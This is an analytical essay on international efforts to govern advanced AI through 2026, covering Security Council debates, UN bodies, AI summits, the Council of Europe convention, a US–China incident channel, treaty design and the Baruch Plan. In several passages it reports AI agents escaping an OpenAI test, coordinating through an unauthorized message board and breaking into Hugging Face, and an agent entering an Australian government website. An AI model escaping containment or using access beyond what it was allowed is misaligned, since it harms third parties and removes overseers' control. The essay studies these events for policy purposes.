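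## What international bodies have decided on advanced AI so far

By early December 2026, no worldwide body had adopted a binding rule on how companies build, test or release advanced AI. Governments had discussed the subject in the Security Council, signed declarations at four summits, and set up a scientific panel and a forum for talks at the UN. The first treaty specifically about AI came from a regional organization, the Council of Europe, and it has wide exemptions.

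### The Security Council in September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and convened the meeting of 23 September, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024. South Korea held another in September 2025. None of those meetings led to a resolution on AI.

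When ministers met in 2026, they had real incidents to discuss. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from an OpenAI test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and reached non-public files, The Indian Express reported. France argued that AI also makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would place the technology within the Council's responsibility for peace and security, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

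Bengio asked governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to set up a shared reporting system. He also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. Bengio said the companies had claimed they "would slow down if they could", and he argued that they can, despite competition.

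Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring AI systems' capabilities and risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

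A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be easy to accept partly because governments have already outlawed the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop them by any method. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to make it a crime for private groups to develop them. A requirement to test AI models before release for the ability to help make these weapons would add more to existing law than a ban would, but governments would first have to agree on the tests and on who may check the results.

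Altman and Amodei also have a commercial interest in common standards, since these would apply to their competitors too. American makers of CFCs had a similar reason to prefer an international rule to a national one. The warnings could still be true, and Bengio, who does not run an AI company, gave a harsher one.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was less alarmed, although his company had been the victim in July. He wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents, but he thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He warned against making decisions out of fear. His company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools restricted what it could do. Rules that limit dangerous uses can therefore also hinder defenders, which is a practical reason not to write them hastily.

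According to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for China's state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Barrot urged governments to make rules together within the UN and build a global system for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted governments to test the most capable models rigorously, see what AI companies are doing, and strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks. In the text of his speech, published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he names the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, as the place to work on this, and does not ask the Council to adopt anything.

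Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI. But he said that each state should decide on the controls for itself, and that international talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus, Shang and Tan report. Three of the five permanent members spoke in favour of some international standards or framework, while Russia and the United States wanted national governments to make the decisions.

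The Council adopted no text that day. The United States could have blocked a resolution or a presidential statement. Members discussed new technology again on 30 October, in a debate on security at sea, and on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts. In the October debate, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, mentioned the risk of losing control of autonomous systems, according to an Egyptian report, El Balad's *الصين تحذر من مخاطر إساءة استخدام التقنيات الناشئة على الأمن البحري*. Neither debate appears to have led to a resolution or statement on advanced AI.

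### What the United States and China say and refuse

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", MeriTalk reported. He was repeating what President Trump had said a day earlier. Trump had also announced that his government would now call AI "superintelligence", a word researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than people.

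Kratsios based his argument partly on democracy, saying that Americans elect representatives to make laws for them and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He also cited existing US efforts, such as working with AI companies to test new models and sharing information about security flaws. He does not see rapid progress as a reason to pause development or restrict it through new global institutions, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

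This objection has some force in the Security Council, where nine governments can in principle create duties for 193. Few voters anywhere could influence those duties or get them repealed. The objection is weaker when a system tested in one country causes harm in another. An American company's agent entered an Australian government website, but Australians cannot vote on how the United States regulates that company. An international rule would give them some influence, though their government would share it with many others.

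Kratsios of the United States supported international dialogue as long as it did not "drift" towards global governance. In practice, his government has accepted non-binding texts and a direct arrangement with China while opposing UN bodies that might one day set rules.

China's position sounds like the opposite. Fu said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that countries should soon form a global framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). A vice foreign minister had told the Council a year earlier that consensus was urgently needed, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Fu also called for better national regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that people must always make the final decisions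 when armed forces use AI.

Much of Fu's speech, however, was about access to technology. He said that every country has the right to choose its own AI products and services, and criticized exclusive groups that force countries to take sides. In November he again warned against defining national security too broadly and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He did not name the United States, but it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. A framework on China's terms would probably have to address those restrictions, so Washington would find it harder to accept even if it wanted safety rules.

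China has also declined to sign some non-binding texts. It took part in the 2024 summit in Seoul but did not join the ministers' statement on AI safety. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present supported a declaration on military AI, and China and the United States were among those that did not.

In the September speech, according to Xinhua, Fu invited other countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated and which is based in Shanghai. Xinhua calls it the first intergovernmental organization for AI, but an organization that promotes cooperation does not necessarily have the power to bind its members. Xinhua's account of the speech includes no proposal to limit what companies may build or to let foreign inspectors examine Chinese developers.

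It is hard to know whether China would accept a binding safety rule until it has to respond to a specific draft. As long as the United States rejects global rules, China can support them in general terms without saying which restrictions it would accept on its own companies.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Assembly had already set up two bodies on AI in August 2025, in a resolution it adopted without a vote. It limited both to non-military uses, leaving autonomous weapons to the separate talks in Geneva.

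The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report assessing existing research on the benefits and risks of AI. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires their work to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which rule to adopt. It has no right to inspect companies or demand their data.

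The United States opposed even this limited panel. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition could not stop the decision because it needed only a majority. It might have had more effect on a proposal to give the panel real powers, such as inspection, because inspectors would need American cooperation, while the current panel relies on published research.

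In September 2026, as the General Assembly's new session opened, the panel published a brief on AI agents that included the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. It described how a large group of OpenAI's agents had left their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and attacked Hugging Face. Governments therefore had an account from scientists the Assembly had appointed, as well as from the companies involved. The panel could not recommend licensing for frontier AI. Its co-chair, Bengio, did so in the Security Council about two weeks later, but a government that dislikes the idea can treat it as one scientist's opinion.

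The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments are supposed to discuss what to do about AI. It is open to every UN member, and companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. After months of consultations, it held its first full session over two days in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Protecting children from harm by AI was a recurring subject.

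A co-chairs' summary requires even less of governments than a presidential statement does, because they do not have to agree on its wording. The Dialogue can therefore produce a summary when members disagree, but a government can ignore it without breaking a commitment. At the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs will try to reach common understandings on the main subjects for international governance. These would carry more political weight than a summary but would still not be binding.

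The Center on International Cooperation sees universal membership as the Dialogue's main strength, because no other AI forum gives every country a formally equal place, but also as its main difficulty, because it is hard to agree on more than what every country will accept. The General Assembly could avoid this difficulty by voting, as it did on the panel's members, though its resolutions on AI would still be recommendations.

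On 23 November, António Guterres called for an international framework on AI within a year. His call did not bind any government, and a Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention but cannot oblige it to act. His term was due to end on 31 December 2026, so his successor would be in office for most of the year he proposed.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Outside the UN, host governments have organized four large AI summits. None of their declarations is legally binding, and a country that dislikes a text can decline to sign it.

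| Summit | Who signed | Who declined | What the signatories left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | None of the governments taking part | Any common safety requirement |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU | China | Thresholds for severe risk, with proposals planned for the Paris summit |
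| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations, including China | The United States and the United Kingdom | The risk thresholds, which do not appear in the statement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom | None of the leading AI powers | Any common safety requirement |

At the Bletchley Park summit, governments recognized that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to keep meeting and to support shared scientific work on the risks, which led to a series of international reports chaired by Bengio.

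The ministers in Seoul came closest to a specific rule. They planned to identify the level of risk at which an AI model would be too dangerous without additional safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies, including one from China, separately made voluntary promises that each would set its own thresholds and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

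In Paris, the French hosts gave more attention to investment, access to AI and the public interest. The summit's statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Nobody had voted to postpone the thresholds, so there was no new deadline and no adjourned session that a government wanting them could ask to resume.

The two governments that refused to sign in Paris, the United States and Britain, had different reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. Britain complained that the text gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not do enough about national security.

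Both signed the New Delhi declaration, which covers many uses of AI, including in science and public services, and relies largely on voluntary initiatives. At the summit, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in much the same terms he later used in the Security Council. The American signature is therefore little indication of whether the United States would accept a binding rule.

More countries signed in New Delhi than in Paris or at Bletchley, but the signatories paid less attention to catastrophic risk than in 2023. Hosts may have weakened the text to attract signatures, but the change could have other causes. France and India wanted their summits to cover more than safety, and many developing countries were more worried about being left without access to AI, so for them a text about access was not a compromise.

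### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to return to AI safety during its year as G20 chair. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly in September that he wanted to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, according to the Otago Daily Times article *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact.

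Burnham asked for urgent agreement on four points, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. First, people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it. He worried that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement.

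The timetable is slower than the official language suggests. The British government said on 27 November that it would give full details of its G20 priorities only after the Miami summit in December, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to a member of parliament. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, was to publish proposals for international standards before the summit, but only for discussion. Any agreement would have to wait until 2027.

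The delay has practical reasons, since Britain does not take over as chair until after Miami and negotiators need a draft before they can agree on one. The G20 is a reasonable place to try because it includes the countries that matter most for advanced AI, but its members work by consensus and its declarations create no legal obligations. The United States, China and Russia would each have to accept the compact, and even if they did, no government would be legally required to let independent experts examine its companies.

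### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature that September. The first signatories included the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, Norway and the European Union. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025, but China has not signed.

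The convention enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, provided that at least three of the ratifications are by Council of Europe members. At the end of 2025, almost sixteen months after the first signatures, it was still not in force. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification would be hard to reconcile with the position Kratsios has taken since.

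Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. They must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, though they do not have to impose one.

The rules are looser for private companies, which build almost all of the most capable systems. Each party can either apply the convention's main obligations to companies or address the risks they create through "other appropriate measures". The United States had reportedly wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities, while the European Union wanted it to cover companies as well. Letting each party choose spared both from giving way, but ratification would not necessarily place any particular duty on a company.

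Three exemptions matter for advanced AI:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

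The research exemption could exclude much of the risk that Bengio described. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test. A government could argue that the convention still covers such tests because they endanger other people's data. It could also argue that the convention doesn't cover them because a test inside a closed environment was never supposed to affect anyone. The convention leaves each party considerable room to decide.

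On Abbott and Snidal's three dimensions, the convention scores high on obligation once in force, but low on precision and delegation. The parties will meet to review one another's reports, and each must have its own oversight body, but the treaty doesn't authorize international inspectors to visit developers or a court to enforce it. It also doesn't limit models' abilities or specifically require testing for loss of control.

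The European Union's AI Act is stricter and already imposes specific duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including foreign companies that sell in Europe. EU members could adopt it by qualified majority because they had agreed decades earlier to be bound by such votes. Governments outside the EU have not accepted a similar arrangement for AI, so the Act shows what a council can do once its members accept binding majority votes more than it offers a model the UN could adopt quickly.

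### The channel between the United States and China

The day after the Security Council meeting, Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Arab News reported that officials from the two countries had already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

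On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In naming the dialogue, the American announcement used Trump's new term, while China's statement a day later referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

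US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was brief and nonbinding, and it concerned a decision that neither military was likely to hand over to a machine. A working incident channel would require more of both countries because each would have to share information it might prefer to keep secret.

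The arrangement rests on announcements by the two governments, so it probably creates no legal duty to report anything. The governments could have made it binding. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that required each to notify the other immediately of certain nuclear accidents and unexplained incidents. They were hostile and still building up their arsenals, but a warning could prevent a war that neither wanted, and the duty to warn did not limit either side's weapons.

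An AI warning has a similar advantage, but an AI incident is harder to recognize than a possible nuclear explosion. OpenAI discovered only days after the attack on Hugging Face that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a Chinese or American company were equally slow to notice, its government would have nothing to report during the attack, even with a good channel. A government may also hesitate to report an incident because the report would reveal what its companies' systems can do and how poorly they were contained. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident, which would make failing to report one harder to justify. The Security Council has not adopted a definition, and two governments could agree on one between themselves much sooner.

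## When the same pattern holds for talks on AI oversight

Shipping rules, the autonomous weapons talks and the pandemic annex stalled for reasons that apply to advanced AI to different degrees. The table lists six conditions that favoured deferral in earlier cases and shows whether each one makes deferral more or less likely for AI.

| Condition | An earlier case | Direction for AI |
|---|---|---|
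| A few states hold most of the capacity | Autonomous weapons | Towards deferral in a large council, away from it in talks between two powers |
| A leading state expects to gain from waiting | Autonomous weapons | Towards deferral |
| The harm from delay falls partly on others | The Covid-19 ceasefire | Towards deferral for limited incidents, away from it for a global loss of control |
| Compliance is hard to verify | Autonomous weapons | Towards deferral, and more strongly each year |
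| States disagree on whether the danger is real | The ozone layer in 1985 | Towards deferral |
| Companies can act before states do | Shipping | Mostly towards deferral |

### Capacity in two countries

The states that build most autonomous weapons can block a treaty or stay out of it. Advanced AI development is at least as concentrated. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI. It also estimates that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped. Scher and colleagues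 work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, and want a worldwide halt.

The UN General Assembly could therefore adopt a strict rule by a large majority without slowing the development that worries its members. But far fewer governments have to agree than in shipping. The ozone negotiators benefited from a similarly small number of producers.

Whether the United States gains from waiting depends on what it expects to happen to its lead. If it expects to lose the lead within months, it has a reason to trade it for limits while it still can. But it may think the lead will grow because its AI systems will speed up its own research, and then it has no reason to concede. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

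A limit adopted now could hold China in second place, so it may also prefer to wait until it has caught up.

### Harm to others and doubts about the danger

Delay over the Covid-19 ceasefire mostly hurt people in war zones. Some AI incidents also do most of their harm outside the AI company's home country. For example, when an American company's agent enters an Australian government website, Australia bears most of the harm.

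Losing control of a far more capable system would be different. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. If so, the leading government would be harmed by its own delay. But its decision would still depend on how much danger it thinks each further month of delay adds.

Suppose a government values an extra month in the lead at 1 and a catastrophe at -1,000. It gains from waiting as long as each month of delay adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If it estimates the increase at 0.02 points, a month's delay brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.2. If it estimates 0.5 points, the expected loss is 5. Two governments can therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about whether to wait, because they estimate the risk differently.

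Nobody can measure that monthly figure. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed today would give contradictory answers, with no clear majority, but thinks their opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent.

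Governments that were unsure about damage to the ozone layer in 1985 soon had measurements of a hole over Antarctica, but they have no equivalent measurement for the risks of AI. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) thought that AI's accident risks were harder to recognize than those of nuclear weapons, and could seem theoretical or even fantastic. The escapes of 2026 have made some of these risks concrete, but a government can accept that agents broke out of a test and still doubt that a much worse accident will follow.

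This doubt is the best reason to wait, but companies hold much of the evidence that could settle it, and the UN's scientific panel cannot require companies to share their data.

### Inspecting chips and software

AI is harder for outsiders to inspect than a ship in port, but easier than a foreign army's software. Training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that come from a few suppliers. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would track these chips and put any group larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in monitored facilities. The H100 is a type of Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

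Inspectors could then check how companies use the chips. With 2025 methods, training a new model requires much faster connections between chips than running an existing one. If inspectors allowed only slow cables, a company could keep serving customers but could not train a large model. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

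Several parts of this plan would be much harder to carry out. Remote monitoring probably still has security flaws, so inspectors would need continuous access to the chips. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would not want to open their computing centres. Researchers can also make AI more capable without extra chips by finding better training methods. The draft would therefore ban some research and have inspectors interview scientists, track their employment and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

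By Fearon's reasoning, doubts about enforcement also discourage serious talks. Delay makes AI rules harder to enforce, whereas a ship will be as easy to inspect next year as it is now. Over time, chips spread to more places, and governments may build secret facilities. If models become good enough to do AI research, inspectors will have to monitor how companies use them as well as how they train them.

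### Companies that move first

Shipowners can order more oil-burning ships while the IMO postpones a decision, and AI companies can likewise train and release new models between two annual meetings. If one of those models is dangerous, a limit on training adopted at the second meeting comes too late to stop it from being trained.

Companies could also slow down before governments act, but each expects its rivals to carry on. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible. Companies in this position might welcome a rule that bound everyone, but the Center on International Cooperation notes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them. Voluntary steps by companies may also reduce the pressure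 on governments to adopt a rule.

### How far AI advances during a postponement

Researchers often measure progress in AI by task length, the time a skilled person would need for a task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), estimate that task length doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year adjournment and 64-fold during a two-year mandate.

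The last column of the table uses a slower doubling time of seven months. This is the figure for 2019 to 2025 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) by METR, a group that tests AI systems.

| Procedure | Time taken | Growth at a four-month doubling | Growth at a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373, from the attacks to adoption | 17 days | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Resolution 2532 on Covid-19, from the pandemic declaration | 16 weeks | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
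| One-year adjournment | 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| MARPOL amendment, from adoption to entry into force | 16 months | 16-fold | 4.9-fold |
| Two-year expert mandate | 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| Mine Ban Treaty, from the CCW conference to entry into force | 34 months | About 360-fold | 29-fold |

These figures extrapolate a trend that is already near the limit of what METR can measure. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in spring 2026 it put one model at "at least 16 hours". Eight times 16 hours is about three working weeks, and 64 times is about half a working year. METR cannot use its current tasks to tell whether a system can handle work of either length. Growth could also slow, and a system that handles tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

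Delay also reduces the protection a rule would give once governments adopt it. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of talks, a run at the upper limit could therefore produce what took 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the talks began, about twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. To give the same protection, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 10²³.

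After a little over four years, 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ did at the start, and companies could reach that level of capability without anyone's permission. The draft's ban on some research is meant to stop this decline in the computation needed, but it could do so only after the agreement entered into force.

Scher and colleagues try to make their agreement work quickly once it is adopted, but their provisions would not shorten the talks needed to adopt it. A technical body could change the limits without a new treaty, unless a small Executive Council vetoed the change. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request.

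### Two designs for leaving an AI agreement

Finke builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues but reaches quite different conclusions about how members should be able to leave.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Accepted reason | Extraordinary events that threaten the country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
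| Duties before leaving | Give up or disable large groups of AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips | None proposed |
| Consequences after leaving | Other parties may act against any attempt to build superintelligence, if necessary by force | Mainly a loss of reputation |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a departing state would spend its year of notice proving that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. It would move its large groups of chips to a place abroad that the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. After it left, other countries could still sabotage, seize or bomb facilities if they had credible evidence that the state was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go further than the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties.

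If the other members could enforce these conditions, few governments would threaten to leave to get better terms, because leaving would mean giving up much of their own AI industry. A small state would probably have to comply. The United States or China could refuse to hand over its chips, and the other members would then have to choose between accepting the refusal and attacking a nuclear power.

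Scher and colleagues recognize the problem, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also place important equipment in other countries, which could seize it if the owner withdrew. These measures would make a threat to leave less credible, even from the two leading powers, but they would also require each to give a rival some control over its computers.

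A severe penalty for leaving could also discourage governments from joining. Suppose a government values membership at 10 if it stays, but sees a 20% chance that it will have to leave. If the penalty for leaving is 2, joining is worth 7.6 on average. If the penalty is the loss of its chips, valued at 60, joining is worth −4 on average.

A hard exit also reassures each member that the others will stay, which makes membership more valuable. In this example, the value of staying would have to rise from 10 to more than 24.5 for the government to prefer the hard exit. A government that is very afraid of superintelligence might value the reassurance that much, but one that doubts the danger probably would not. The design by Scher and colleagues would therefore work best among governments that already agree, and it could keep out those whose participation is most in doubt.

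Finke's shorter notice period would make joining easier. Finke bases it on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would need to be able to leave within that time to stay ahead. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice.

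A four-month notice period would do less to discourage threats to leave. A member could keep its chips and prepare before giving notice, risking little except its reputation. The others would have only four months to respond, whereas the Universal Postal Union needed about eleven months to reform its rates and keep the United States in.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty limited warships and barred members from leaving for about 14 years. Once that period was over, one member's notice could end the treaty for all of them, and Japan gave notice in 1934. Barring withdrawal postponed the problem of members leaving, though for a useful length of time.

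The five-year term would give members another way to apply pressure. During those years, a new organization would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. Finke would reverse the order of the ozone treaties, starting with restrictions and deferring the conditions for lifting them. If members failed to agree during the five years, they would remain bound, so deferral would favour caution.

When the term ended, the parties would have to agree on conditions for relaxing the limits or on an extension. A member that wanted to resume development could refuse both and let the agreement lapse without threatening to leave. Finke also warns that companies expecting a lapse could spend the final months preparing to expand.

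### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The closest precedent for a binding agreement on AI is an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946, the first session of the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June, the commission's American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control uranium from the mine onwards and run the most dangerous plants. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation.

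Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's ratification, and the veto would remain.

The commission adopted a report based on the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the veto over punishments the only major point of disagreement. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority, but argued that removing the veto over sanctions contradicted the UN Charter and undermined the Security Council.

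The vote was not binding because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The plan also needed a treaty. According to a US Department of Energy history, which dates the vote to 31 December, the plan had no chance of adoption by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

Meanwhile, the Security Council kept the subject open. In March 1947, it unanimously asked the commission to continue its work and write another report. In June 1948, it sent the commission's reports to the General Assembly. On 16 September 1949, eighteen days after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, it forwarded two more resolutions and the records of the discussion. The Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, received much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed.

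Historians disagree about whether the plan was a real offer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published in the 1970s, introduces the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. Others, including the historians Melvyn Leffler and David Painter, have questioned whether the American government was seeking agreement. Baruch had made late changes to an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

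Different wording, such as a softer punishment clause, probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think its failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union had grown since early 1945, their interests conflicted around the world, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had. The Soviet Union was also rushing to build its own bomb, and either American version of the plan would have required it to stop.

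People who apply the case to AI also draw different lessons from it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure on governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It adds that bitter rivals can cooperate, as the later American and Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons showed.

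Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single case. Private companies lead the development of AI, while governments controlled early nuclear technology. Limits on AI are also harder to verify, and AI has more economic uses. They point out that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. That could give the leader in AI more reason to wait than the United States had in 1946.

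The United States led in atomic weapons in 1946 and proposed international limits on them. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had argued in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. They wanted an international agreement because they expected to lose that lead. The Soviet Union was behind and could improve its position by waiting. In AI, the leader rejects global limits, while its main competitor supports them in general terms. A leader or a competitor may therefore delay if it expects to bargain from a stronger position later.

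Scher and colleagues' approach to the veto is closer to Gromyko's than to Baruch's. The Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China, would have to approve surprise inspections by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, each country could gather its own intelligence, see all the data inspectors collected, and act alone if it had credible evidence of cheating.

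### Reasons to expect a different outcome

The United States and China might not need a council, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their missile defences directly, in a 1972 treaty. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to the agreement they propose, beginning with a joint declaration by the two leaders. The governments would then set up secure channels, notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems. The US–China channel announced in September 2026 could be an early step of this kind.

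Assessments of US-China relations on AI differ. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that a summit in May helped the two governments discuss AI more pragmatically. Three months later, Brookings, an American think tank, published the briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). An analysis in Just Security, an online journal, found that the two countries' 2025 AI plans took opposite approaches to multilateral cooperation but were converging in three policy areas.

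Talks between only two parties can still be delayed. The war of attrition model has only two players, and the United States and China held up the Covid-19 resolution by themselves. The two governments could agree to a halt without a large council, but if the estimate by Scher and colleagues is right, they would probably need other countries to join within a couple of years to keep it effective.

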